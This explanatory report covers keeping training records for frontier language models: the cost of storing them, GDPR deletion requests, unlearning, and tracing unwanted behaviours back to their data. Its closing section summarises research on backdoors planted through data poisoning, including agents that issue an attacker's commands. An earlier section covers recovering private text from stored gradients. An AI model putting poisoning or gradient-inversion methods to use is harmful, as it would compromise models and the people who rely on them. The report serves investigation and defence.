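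Compression should defeat DAGER's check for most training examples. If Q shrinks every input to 32 numbers, a passage of a few dozen different tokens usually fills the whole 32-dimensional space, so every token in the vocabulary passes the check. The check could still expose a shorter passage, especially in a store with larger grids.

The direct evidence on compressed gradients is mixed, and none of it comes from an attribution store. In *Matrix Sketching for Secure Collaborative Machine Learning* (2019), compressing the calculation with random matrices completely stopped an early attack on small images. LoRA offers a more recent comparison, though its gradients shrink either the inputs or the errors, while a gradient store shrinks both. DAGER's attack also works on LoRA fine-tuning, and *MineGrad* (2026) describes another, which recovers different tokens from different columns of a LoRA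 matrix. For images, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) explains that fewer gradients make the original more ambiguous, but an attacker can compensate with a pretrained image generator, which favours realistic pictures.

A language model could play the same role for text, and a store is large enough to hold the information. Choe and colleagues' store keeps about 3,500 bytes per token, while a token fits in 4. Checking for a suspected passage is easier. An attacker who has the passage, the compression matrices and a checkpoint from near the right training step can compute the passage's gradient and look for a close match in the store.

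Until someone tests these attacks on a real store, developers should protect the store as carefully as the corpus. When they delete a document, they should also delete its vectors. But if they delete the original gradient, they can no longer exactly recompute the embeddings of earlier examples, because each embedding depends on every later gradient.

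## What a full set of records would cost for a frontier model

A hypothetical pretraining run can show what a developer would pay to keep every kind of record at once for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The model has 1 trillion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, in sequences of 4,096 tokens and batches of 16 million tokens. The run therefore processes about 4.9 billion sequences in 1.25 million steps.

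The example has to be hypothetical because the leading companies publish so little about their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, dataset size or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. Among developers that still report figures, parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, and leading models trained for more than 100 days on tens of trillions of tokens.

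*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar run in detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its larger, 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 33 trillion tokens. Its batches grew to 94.4 million tokens, so the run took fewer steps than the hypothetical one would. DeepSeek also lengthened its sequences from about 4,000 tokens to a million, which reduces the number of log entries and stored gradients.

### The size of each record

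| Record | Assumption | Size | Storage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order log | 8 bytes per sequence | 39 GB | $10 |
| Execution log | 32 bytes per sequence | 156 GB | $39 |
| Tokenized corpus | 4 bytes per token | 80 TB | $20,000 |
| Compressed gradients | 65,536 two-byte numbers per sequence | 640 TB | $161,000 |
| 100 full checkpoints | 14 bytes per parameter | 1,400 TB | $353,000 |
| Total | | 2,120 TB | $534,000 |

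The prices assume $21 per terabyte per month, Amazon's standard cloud rate for large volumes.

The execution log has one record per sequence, as in Abdullah X's test. The corpus needs more than two bytes per token because two bytes can represent only 65,536 different tokens, while DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 128,000. Three bytes would be enough, but four are easier for software to handle.

The 14 bytes per parameter in a checkpoint consist of a two-byte copy for most calculations, a more precise four-byte copy, and four bytes for each of AdamW's two running averages. A developer could drop the two-byte copy and recreate it by rounding the precise one. Using the Muon optimizer, as DeepSeek did for most of its parameters, would save another four bytes per parameter because Muon keeps only one running average.

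The table leaves out data lineage, whose size depends on how many documents the developer collected. A filtering log like the one sketched earlier for Olmo 3's 252.6 billion documents would add about 10 terabytes, which would cost about $2,500 a year to store. The raw web pages would take far more space.

Uncompressed gradients would be too expensive to store. At two bytes per parameter, each sequence's gradient would take 2 terabytes, and all of them together about 10 zettabytes. Storing them at the same rate would cost around $2.5 trillion a year. The compressed store would be much easier to write, growing by about 74 megabytes per second over a 100-day run.

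### What storage costs now

Cloudian, a storage company, lists Amazon's standard monthly rates as $23 per terabyte for the first 50 terabytes, $22 per terabyte for the next 450, and $21 per terabyte after that. With the higher rates on the first 500 terabytes, the yearly total is about $540,000.

Other providers charge less. *The Storage Squeeze* (Vervaet, 2026) lists monthly prices of $6.95 per terabyte for Backblaze and $7.99 for Wasabi. At those prices, the full set would cost $177,000 to $203,000 a year. IBM's *Flexible pricing* advertises an all-inclusive rate starting at $10 for new workloads.

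Amazon's cheapest tier, Deep Archive, costs about $1 per terabyte per month, or $25,000 a year for the whole set. According to AWS's pricing page, *Amazon S3*, a customer who wants to use archived data also pays to retrieve it and pays the standard rate to store a temporary copy, while still paying for the archive. A customer who deletes or overwrites data within 180 days still pays for the full 180 days.

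These terms suit checkpoints, which may sit unused for years and would cost $280 each to retrieve at $20 per terabyte. They are a poor fit for a gradient store, because every search reads all of it. Retrieving the store once would cost $12,800, plus about $14,000 for each month the developer kept the retrieved copy. Putting only the checkpoints in Deep Archive would bring the total to about $205,000 a year.

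A developer who plans to keep records for a decade shouldn't count on storage prices falling. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that solid-state drives and hard drives have doubled in price because of demand from AI data centres. *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026) reports that NetApp raised prices for its hard-drive systems by up to 40%.

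Buying solid-state drives for the gradient store would cost nearly $500,000, before the cost of servers and spare copies. The store would need 22 drives of 30 terabytes each, which Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* prices at $22,600 apiece. The article also says that hard-drive supply is sold out through 2027.

### Storage compared with training

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two for the forward pass, two to carry the errors back through the network, and two to compute the gradients of the weights. If the hypothetical model used all its parameters for every token, the run would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. On H100 GPUs running at 40% of their peak speed, that would take about 84 million GPU-hours and cost about $170 million at $2 an hour.

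But many large models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. DeepSeek's model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters. If the hypothetical model used 50 billion of its trillion, the same calculation would give about $8.4 million. The real figure would probably be higher, because this design makes it harder to keep GPUs busy.

Published estimates for the most expensive models are larger than either. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. The institute notes considerable uncertainty because the estimate relies mostly on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

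| Training run | Cost of training | One year of full records |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate | $490 million | 0.1% |
| Hypothetical run, all parameters active | $170 million | 0.3% |
| Hypothetical run, 50 billion active | $8.4 million | 6% |

The Grok 4 row applies the hypothetical run's storage bill to Grok 4's training cost, since the real size of its records isn't public.

The records cost more relative to training for a mixture-of-experts model because a checkpoint includes every parameter, while the training cost depends on the parameters each token uses. At the standard rate, five years of storage would cost about a third as much as the cheaper run. Archiving the checkpoints would reduce that to an eighth.

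Full records would be a smaller share of a company's total spending than of the cost of its final training run. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up less than half of research computing costs at all three companies it compared, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to work such as experiments, most of which wouldn't need full records.

### How many checkpoints to keep

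Checkpoints make up about two-thirds of the storage, so their number is the main thing a developer can adjust. With n evenly spaced checkpoints, a random step is on average half an interval after the previous checkpoint, so the developer has to replay an average of 1/(2n) of the run to reach it. With 100 checkpoints, that is 0.5% of the run, or 6,250 steps.

| Checkpoints | Storage per year | Average replay | Cost, all parameters active | Cost, 50 billion active |
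|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $35,000 | 5% | $8.5 million | $420,000 |
| 100 | $353,000 | 0.5% | $850,000 | $42,000 |
| 1,000 | $3.5 million | 0.05% | $85,000 | $4,200 |

Saving the state at every one of the 1.25 million steps would take 17.5 exabytes and cost $4.4 billion a year.

The best number depends on how often the developer expects to replay part of the run. If s is the price of keeping one checkpoint for the whole retention period, r the number of replays and C the cost of training, then:

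```
total cost = n·s + r·C / (2n)
best n = √( r·C / (2s) )
```

Keeping one checkpoint for five years costs about $17,600 at the standard rate. At that rate, the combined cost of storage and replay for the $170 million run is lowest with 69 checkpoints for one replay and 220 for ten. For the $8.4 million run, the numbers are 15 and 49. Deep Archive storage is cheap enough to make the best numbers more than four times as high. A hundred checkpoints is therefore a sensible round number, though a developer of a mixture-of-experts model who pays standard rates could keep fewer.

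The 0.5% only covers restoring the model to its state at a given step, which is enough to compute an example's gradient there or check one update. To see how the final model would differ without the example, the developer must continue to the end of the run. For an example at a random step, this means replaying an average of about 50.5% of the run with 100 checkpoints, and still about 50% with a million. That costs about $86 million on the more expensive run.

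Removing several examples requires a longer replay than removing one, because the replay has to begin before the first of them. If 100 sequences are scattered at random, the first usually appears about 1% of the way through training, leaving 99% to repeat. Abdullah X also warns that large, scattered deletions can force an almost complete replay. Extra checkpoints barely shorten it.

The checkpoints published for open research models give an idea of what their developers keep. At Pythia's spacing of one per 1,000 steps, the hypothetical run would have 1,250 checkpoints, which would cost $4.4 million a year to store at the standard rate. There is much less evidence for frontier models. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions returning to earlier states after loss spikes, so the company must have kept some checkpoints during training. But recovering from a spike requires only recent ones, so this doesn't show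 that it kept a series covering the whole run.

DeepSeek's response to the spikes also shows why an ordinary checkpoint may not be enough for exact replay. After a spike, its software automatically rolled training back a short way and temporarily switched on anticipatory routing, which uses parameters from an earlier step to choose which experts process each token. To replay such a stretch, a developer needs to know when the method was on and have either those older parameters or the saved routing choices.

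The later stages of training would add checkpoints. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained one final model to imitate them. Tracing a behaviour through that process would require records for the specialists too. If the hypothetical developer trained ten specialists of the same size and kept ten full checkpoints of each, its checkpoint storage would double.

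### What attribution would cost at this scale

*LoRIF* warns that storage would still limit attribution for models with more than 100 billion parameters and billions of training examples, even with a petabyte available. Its measurements suggest that the 640 terabytes in the budget may be too little. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, its stores used 0.09 to 0.37 mebibytes per example, so 4.9 billion sequences would take up 460 terabytes to 1.9 petabytes.

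The larger store also gave better results, with a tail-patch gain of 0.39 percentage points compared with 0.26. The budget allows 0.125 mebibytes per sequence, for a model 14 times as large as Apertus and sequences eight times as long. That holds the same number of values that Chang and colleagues kept for a model with 8 billion parameters. Nobody has tested whether so few values are enough for a model with a trillion parameters.

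Searching the store would be manageable. The server in *LoRIF* took 13 minutes to process a 1.76-terabyte store, most of it spent loading the data. At that speed, searching 640 terabytes would take a little over three days on one server, or less than an hour on 100.

Making the store after training would be the expensive part because it requires another pass through the data. Compressing the inputs and errors first avoids most of the computation in the last two of the six operations, but the other four remain, so the pass takes at least two-thirds as much computation as training. That would cost about $113 million if all parameters are active and $5.6 million if 50 billion are.

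Saving the gradients during training should be much cheaper. Nautiyal measured an overhead of 2.6 to 11.3% on small models. If that held at this scale, which is a big assumption, it would add $4 million to $19 million to the $170 million run.

MAGIC would be far more expensive. One query would cost three to five times as much as training, or $510 million to $850 million on the larger estimate and $25 million to $42 million on the smaller. The developer might still get no useful answer, since Lee and colleagues' attempts failed on much shorter runs.

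### Costs besides storage

Exact replay also requires training to be deterministic, which slows it by 2% in Megatron Core. A slowdown of that size would add $3.4 million to the cost of the $170 million run, enough to store the full set of records for more than six years. It would add about $170,000 to the $8.4 million run, enough for four months of storage.

How much determinism slows training depends on the software. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that it lowers the throughput of FlashAttention-4, a widely used attention program, by up to 25%, compared with up to 38% for the previous version. The whole run slows down less because attention is only part of the work. Qiang and colleagues made complete transformer blocks run about 5% faster on average by improving the scheduling of deterministic attention, which matched their experience of training on thousands of GPUs. On the $170 million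 run, a 5% difference is worth roughly $8 million.

DeepSeek reports that its deterministic programs have minimal overhead, but its engineers had to rewrite a lot of software. In one part of the attention calculation, each processing unit now adds to its own buffer, and a later step combines the buffers in a fixed order. For the experts, they fixed the order in which tokens travel between GPUs. They replaced NVIDIA's standard matrix library so that a token's result wouldn't depend on the other tokens in its batch.

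A company that already wants determinism for debugging, as DeepSeek did, would pay little extra to use it for tracing.

Someone also has to maintain the records, test that replays still work and keep the old software running. Five engineers at an assumed $500,000 a year each would cost $2.5 million, nearly five times the storage bill. In an earlier analysis of frontier models, Epoch AI estimated that research and development staff made up 29 to 49% of total development costs.

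The cost of securing these records is harder to estimate. A thief who took one of the last checkpoints would have a nearly finished model and the optimizer state needed to continue training it. Keeping 100 checkpoints therefore means protecting many valuable copies for years. The corpus may contain private information, and the gradient store might reveal some of it even without the text. Encryption and offline storage reduce these risks, but they make questions about the data slower to answer.

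The records can also create legal exposure. A corpus and order log could prove that a company never trained on a novelist's book, or that it trained on the book three times. The opposing side in a lawsuit may demand any records the company has kept. For a company facing large claims, this risk could easily outweigh a storage bill of half a million dollars a year.

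## Deletion requests

When someone asks a company to delete their data, the company may have to erase the stored copy and also undo its effect on a finished model. Erasing the copy is quick once the company has found it, but undoing its effect can mean training the model again, which may cost millions of dollars.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require a company to erase their personal data in some cases, such as when the company has used the data unlawfully, or when the person objects to its use and the company has no compelling reason to continue. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, such as a signed forum post. Instructions for repairing a gear hub probably don't qualify if no name or username is attached.

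The right to deletion clearly covers a company's files. Whether it also covers a model depends on whether the model holds personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, set out a test for this in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under this test, a model is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to get personal data about anyone in its training set, either by extracting it from the parameters or by querying the model. The GDPR doesn't apply to running an anonymous model, even if the developer broke the law when training it.

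This test concerns what people can extract from a model, so trying to extract the data is more useful than computing influence scores.

If a developer used some of its training data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase that data. If that isn't possible, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says regulators can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. A developer that can use its lineage record to separate the unlawfully used data is therefore less likely to have to erase the whole dataset or the model.

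In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Its 2022 settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, required the company to delete algorithms built on children's data. To comply with such an order, a company needs to know which models used the data, but not how much the data affected them.

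*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), guidance from France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, separates requests about training data from requests about models. It accepts that a developer may refuse to retrain a model if the cost would be disproportionate. In one example, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model trained on public sources, and the developer may in principle refuse. In another, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. The CNIL also warns that, as techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

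EU governments want to write a similar compromise into the GDPR for sensitive data, such as health records, that ends up in training sets by accident. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the position they agreed in October 2026 would require companies to delete such data when they find it. If deletion is technically impossible, companies would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties. An earlier draft also made an exception where deletion would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. None of this is law yet, and Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.

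Keeping data out of training avoids having to remove it from a model later. Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages read by AI agents. The EDPB suggests that developers wait a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can object while the data is still easy to delete.

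### Following one request

Suppose the person who wrote the gear-hub post had signed it with their name and town, and now asks the developer of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model to delete the post. The CNIL recommends that the developer tell the writer whether it understands the request to cover the training data or the model.

The developer first looks for the post. The CNIL suggests asking for the page's web address and indexing the corpus by address, as Common Crawl does. Searching by address would miss the scraper's copy, but the developer can find it through the record of the duplicate cluster. The developer can find the forum reply with a text search, and the numbered guide through the generation log. The reply also contains another person's writing, so the developer should remove only the quotation. If the developer has shared the dataset, it must also notify the recipients,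 unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

A developer with poor records would have less to do to answer a deletion request. The GDPR doesn't require it to keep the address of every scraped page, and if it can't identify people in its data, the CNIL doesn't expect it to keep the data just to answer requests. It can reply that it can't find the author in its data, although the author may then supply more information. The developer still has to document its sources well enough to show that it follows the law, and the risk of having to erase a whole model is another reason to keep better records.

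Next, the order log shows when the model trained on the text. It might list four sequences, at steps 180,000, 410,000, 700,000 and 1,100,000 of the 1.25 million steps. Before choosing a remedy, the developer should check whether the model has memorised the author's details, for example by giving it the beginning of the post and asking it to continue. The CNIL notes that a correct answer may be a guess based on other data, or may come from a web search connected to the model. If it came from a search, retraining wouldn't help.

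With 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, the last one before the text appeared is at step 175,000. Replaying the run from there without the four sequences means repeating 86% of it. That would cost about $146 million if all parameters are active, or $7.2 million if 50 billion are. If the original run took 100 days, the replay would take 86, plus the time to repeat any later stages of training. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond, which the company can extend by two months for complex requests.

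Few regulators would demand this for a post about bicycles. The developer would more likely delete the stored copies, filter the author's details from the model's output, and leave the post out of the next model's training data. The CNIL accepts periodic retraining that handles many requests together, with filters used in the meantime. Developers should also require customers to switch to the updated model, since the old one will still contain the data.

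Even exact retraining, which removes the post's influence, might not remove the author's name and town from the model. If a cycling club's website lists both, the new model can learn them from there.

### How much of the run to repeat

The developer had to repeat 86% of the run because one of the four sequences above appeared fairly early. Abdullah X gives a formula for the average case.

Suppose a run has T positions, each holding one sequence, and m sequences to delete are scattered among them at random. The deleted sequences divide the remaining T − m positions into m + 1 gaps, counting those before the first deletion and after the last. No gap is likelier to be long than any other, so each has the same average length:

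```
average gap = (T − m) / (m + 1)
```

The developer can keep only the training in the gap before the first deletion. Even with a checkpoint at exactly the right place, the average share of the run to repeat is:

```
share = 1 − (T − m) / (T·(m + 1))
      = m·(T + 1) / (T·(m + 1))
      ≈ m / (m + 1)
```

When T is large, one deletion means repeating about 50% of the run on average, four mean about 80%, and twenty mean about 95%. When Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the examples from the Pythia 2.8B run, the first removed example appeared at step 2. The replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

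Handling requests in batches is much cheaper. A single deletion costs an average of $85 million on the $170 million run. If the developer collects 1,000 requests and repeats the whole run once, each deletion costs $170,000. But the people who asked first have to wait, so the developer needs filters for longer.

The amount of training that must be repeated also depends on where the deleted examples appear in the run. In Abdullah X's tests on Pythia 160M, deleting 20 early examples meant repeating the whole run, while deleting 203 late ones meant repeating 41% of it. A developer could therefore put the sources most likely to attract deletion requests near the end of training, but this would also make personal details easier to extract, since Wei and colleagues found that models memorise text more strongly when it comes late.

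### Training separate parts

Developers can also reduce the retraining a deletion requires by limiting each example's influence to one part of the model. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each one. The system then combines the models' outputs, for example by voting. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues introduced the method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021).

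Suppose a developer divides a million documents into ten shards of 100,000, and each shard into ten slices. The developer trains a separate model on each shard in ten equally long stages, adding one more slice at each stage and saving a checkpoint before it. If someone asks to delete a document in slice 7 of shard 3, the developer returns to that shard's checkpoint from before stage 7 and repeats the last four stages without the document. That is 40% of the training for one shard, or 4% of the training for all ten.

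The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If m deletions fall at random among S shards, the chance that a given shard escapes all of them is (1 − 1/S)^m, so the average share of shards to retrain is:

```
share = 1 − (1 − 1/S)^m
```

The table compares this with replaying a single model. It ignores the further saving from slices.

| Examples to delete | Single model | 10 shards | 100 shards |
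|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 80% | 34% | 4% |
| 20 | 95% | 88% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | Nearly 100% | 63% |

Copies of one post may fall into several shards, and to delete the post the developer would then have to retrain the model for each of those shards. Keeping each person's documents together in one shard, and doing the same for each cluster of near-copies, would prevent this, but the developer would need good lineage records before training starts.

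SISA lowers accuracy because each model learns from only part of the data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, Bourtoule and colleagues made retraining only 1.36 times as fast and lost a little accuracy, even though they started from pretrained models. A large language model could lose much more. If the hypothetical model's 20 trillion training tokens were split into ten shards, each of the ten resulting models would train on only 2 trillion. The developer would also have to run all ten for every answer, so SISA is a poor fit for pretraining.

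Abdullah X describes three newer designs that keep one shared model and confine the private data to small parts that are easier to replace. S3T trains separate add-on components, one after another, on different portions of the data. LMEraser divides private data among separately tuned prompts, which are inputs that steer the model without changing its main parameters. The third, by Muresanu and colleagues, puts examples in the model's context instead of fine-tuning on them, so deletion doesn't require undoing any gradient updates.

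These designs could work well for a hospital that adapts a model to patient records, because the hospital knows in advance which data is private. They wouldn't help the person who wrote the gear-hub post, because that text went into the shared model during pretraining along with billions of other web pages.

### Editing the finished model

Most research on unlearning for language models tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model. One simple method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training and changes the parameters to raise the loss on the text to be forgotten:

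```
θ ← θ + η·g
```

The loss has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point and can damage the rest of the model. Abdullah X notes that researchers for this reason developed a more stable alternative, negative preference optimization. Neither method is meant to calculate what the parameters would have been without the text.

Influence functions estimate this, so a developer could make the change they predict. In the earlier regression with four examples, that would remove only three-fifths of the effect of the example (2, 3). For a large neural network, the estimate also has the other weaknesses of influence functions.

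A model that no longer repeats a text may still hold the information in it. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du et al., 2025) shows that private information can still leak substantially after unlearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu et al., 2025) shows that knowledge a model appears to have forgotten can sometimes return quickly. In a 2026 position paper, Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the word "unlearning" for methods that only suppress an answer.

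Behavioural tests can also make a successful deletion look like a failure. Abdullah X's exact deletion from Llama barely changed the model's scores, so it would have failed a test based only on changes in the model's answers.

The results of approximate unlearning can also depend heavily on the starting model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, trained the same image classifier with 75 different seeds and applied several unlearning methods to each copy. They then measured how accurately each copy still recognised the images it was supposed to forget. For a method called SSD, this accuracy had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points between copies. SSD always gives the same result on the same model, so repeating it on one copy would have revealed none of this variation.

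At that level of variation, estimating SSD's average result to within one percentage point would take about 1,750 separately trained models. Lanyon and colleagues found this variation only after correcting an error in SSD's published code that had made the results on forgotten images look far more consistent. Two other methods hardly varied on this measure, but the problem also appeared in experiments with language models. A developer therefore can't rely on a published success with someone else's model and has to test the method on its own model.

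Filters check a model's output without changing the model. The CNIL prefers general rules that detect and disguise personal details to a blacklist of people who have asked for deletion. A blacklist is a sensitive record, and a model that gives no output for one name may reveal that this person objected. Filters offer little protection if the developer publishes the model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model without the filters.

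### Records that should themselves be erased

The records needed to carry out a deletion may contain the data that someone wants deleted. Checkpoints are the largest problem. In the gear-hub example, 86 of the 100 checkpoints were saved after training first used the post, and each might reveal the author's details. If the developer replays the run, it can save clean checkpoints along the way and delete the old ones. Abdullah X tested only single requests, so no one has yet shown that this works reliably for a long series of them. If the developer uses a filter instead, the old checkpoints still carry the post's influence.

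Deleting a training example also makes it impossible to trace influence exactly in the original run. Suppose the developer erases the gear-hub post, and an investigator later asks how another file affected the original model. An exact answer would require replaying the run without that file but with the post, which is no longer available. The investigator could measure the file's effect on a run without the post, but that run produces a different model.

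Stored gradients raise a similar problem because someone might be able to reconstruct text from them. The EDPB considers that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form that only a machine can read. Its opinion concerns models, but the same reasoning could apply to gradients if an attacker could realistically recover personal details from them.

The order log contains no text, but its identifiers can still be personal, such as a web address that includes a username. Abdullah X's replay keeps the identifiers of deleted examples to mark which positions to blank out. The developer could overwrite them with a generic marker, but the log would then fail the checks that protect it against tampering and damage.

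Abdullah X suggests keyed pseudonyms instead. A program combines each identifier with a secret key to produce a marker that looks random:

```
marker = F(secret key, identifier)
```

An ordinary hash would be weaker, because anyone who suspected that a page was in the log could hash its address and look for a match. With a keyed marker, they would also need the key. But the developer has the key and can still link a marker to its page, so the log may remain personal data for the developer. Cornelißen explains that under the EU governments' proposal, pseudonymised data wouldn't count as personal for a third party who can't identify the person. An auditor without the key might therefore be able to use the log more freely than the developer.

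Destroying the key would make the log safer, but the developer could no longer look up a new request by its identifier or recognise the same page if a crawler collected it again. To keep a deleted post from returning, the developer needs some record of what to reject.

Encrypting each sequence's stored text and gradients with a separate key would make selective deletion easier. The developer could destroy one key to make that sequence's records unreadable everywhere, including in backups. Keys for the hypothetical run's 4.9 billion sequences would take up about 157 gigabytes at 32 bytes each. The method only works if no copy of the destroyed key survives, and it can't remove one person's data from a checkpoint, which mixes the effects of every example the model had trained on by then.

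Retention limits are simpler. A developer could delete the gradient store and most checkpoints a fixed time after it withdraws a model, and keep a small, pseudonymised order log for longer. This puts less personal data at risk, but someone may discover a planted backdoor or a copied book after the limit has passed. The GDPR allows companies to keep data they need for legal claims, although a company can't always predict which claims it will face. Copies of the model may also remain in use long after its withdrawal, especially if the developer published the parameters.

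## Finding the training data behind a poisoned or unwanted behaviour

An investigator looking into an unwanted behaviour has to find the documents that caused it, whereas someone handling a deletion request already knows which document is involved. Sometimes the behaviour is unintended, and sometimes it comes from data poisoning, in which someone deliberately adds examples to the training data to make the model misbehave. Poisoning often creates a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The model that writes insecure code after a particular phrase may have one. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the phrase, so the developer may not notice the problem until long after training.

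### How little poison is enough

The number of planted documents needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as models grow, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would mean planting more text for larger models. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each model's data. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise.

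At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 weren't. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but its backdoor was about as strong and appeared at a similar point in training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. In fine-tuning too, the number of planted examples mattered most, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

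If 250 documents were also enough for the hypothetical trillion-parameter model, about one in 20 million of its training sequences would contain planted text. Nobody has tested this on a model that large, and Anthropic describes the result as applying to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

The number of poisoned examples needed may not be constant for every kind of poison. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning data that gives a model a favourable opinion of a person, country or religion. The effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, and 2,000 among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. A likely reason for the difference is that ordinary answers counteract a general change in opinion, whereas clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger and so does little to weaken the backdoor.

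In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more harmful backdoor survives the later stages of training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for three models, then trained each on clean data to be an agent that runs commands on a computer. With the more effective of two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. Agents trained without the poison never issued the command.

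The backdoor barely showed after pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. It emerged during fine-tuning on clean data, so an investigator who compared the model before and after fine-tuning would wrongly blame the fine-tuning data.

### An investigation step by step

| Step | Records it needs | What the investigator loses without them |
|---|---|---|
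| Reproduce the behaviour | The prompt, exact model version and sampling settings | A test to run on other checkpoints |
| Find when it appeared | Checkpoints from the whole run | A way to narrow the search to part of the run |
| Rank the examples from that period | Order log and corpus, ideally with a gradient store | A shortlist of examples the model really used |
| Group them by source | Data lineage | Signs that separate files have a common origin |
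| Retrain without them | Full checkpoint, execution log and data from later stages | A direct test of whether they caused the behaviour |

The investigator first measures how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose the model writes insecure code in 60 of 100 answers when the prompt contains a particular phrase, and in 5 of 100 when it doesn't. The investigator can then test any checkpoint for the same difference. They should run the saved parameters without web search or a hidden system prompt, since either could be causing the behaviour.

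If the behaviour appeared abruptly and stayed, the investigator can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half of the run that can't contain the change, and repeat. Seven tests are enough for 100 checkpoints, because seven halvings can narrow up to 128 possibilities to one. For the hypothetical model, this narrows the search from 4.9 billion sequences to the 49 million used between two adjacent checkpoints.

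The shortcut can fail if the behaviour comes and goes. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned Pythia model on clean data, its backdoor slowly weakened. Running the same prompts on all 100 checkpoints is usually safer, and it takes much less compute than retraining. For a backdoor like the one in Hu and colleagues' agents, the investigator could give each pretraining checkpoint the same short fine-tuning before testing it.

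The interval where a behaviour appears may contain only some of the documents that caused it. If 250 planted documents are spread evenly through the run, each of the 100 intervals contains two or three. The backdoor becomes visible once enough of them have accumulated, so most of the responsible documents are in earlier intervals. The investigator should therefore start with the interval where the behaviour appears to find the first few documents.

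Even finding the planted sequences is difficult. If an attribution method ranks them in the top 0.01% of the interval, which is a very good result, the shortlist still contains 4,900 sequences, very few of which were planted.

Grouping the shortlist by source can make planted sequences stand out. Suppose one website supplied a millionth of the training data, or 49 sequences in this interval. If the scores were unrelated to the source, an average of 0.0049 of its sequences would be on the shortlist, and the chance of three or more would be about one in 50 million. Even with a million websites of that size, the chance that any of them had three or more on the shortlist would be only 2%.

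Pages on one site often cover the same subject, so their scores aren't independent of the source. A site that teaches computer security might have many pages on the list for innocent reasons, so someone has to read them. If the pages look suspicious, they can use the lineage record to find the site's other pages and the order log to see when the model trained on each. An investigator who starts with three documents from one interval can then find the other 247.

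The final step is to retrain without the suspected documents and see whether the behaviour disappears. With 250 documents scattered through the training data, an exact replay would take nearly as much compute as the original training, and the developer would also have to repeat the later training stages. As a control, the investigator should remove an equal number of similar documents from other sources in a separate run.

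An experiment that needs less compute is to add the suspected documents to a clean model's training data and see whether it learns the behaviour. Souly and colleagues did something similar by resuming a Pythia run from its halfway point with planted text mixed in. This can show that the documents can cause the behaviour, but not that they caused it in the original run.

### Early tracing of poisoned images

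*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes the first system for tracing an attack back to poisoned training data, which worked on classifiers. The system starts with one input that a model misclassified because of poisoning. It calculates a gradient in the model's last layer for each training example and sorts the examples into two clusters by gradient. It then adjusts a copy of the model to forget one cluster while keeping what the model learned from the rest.

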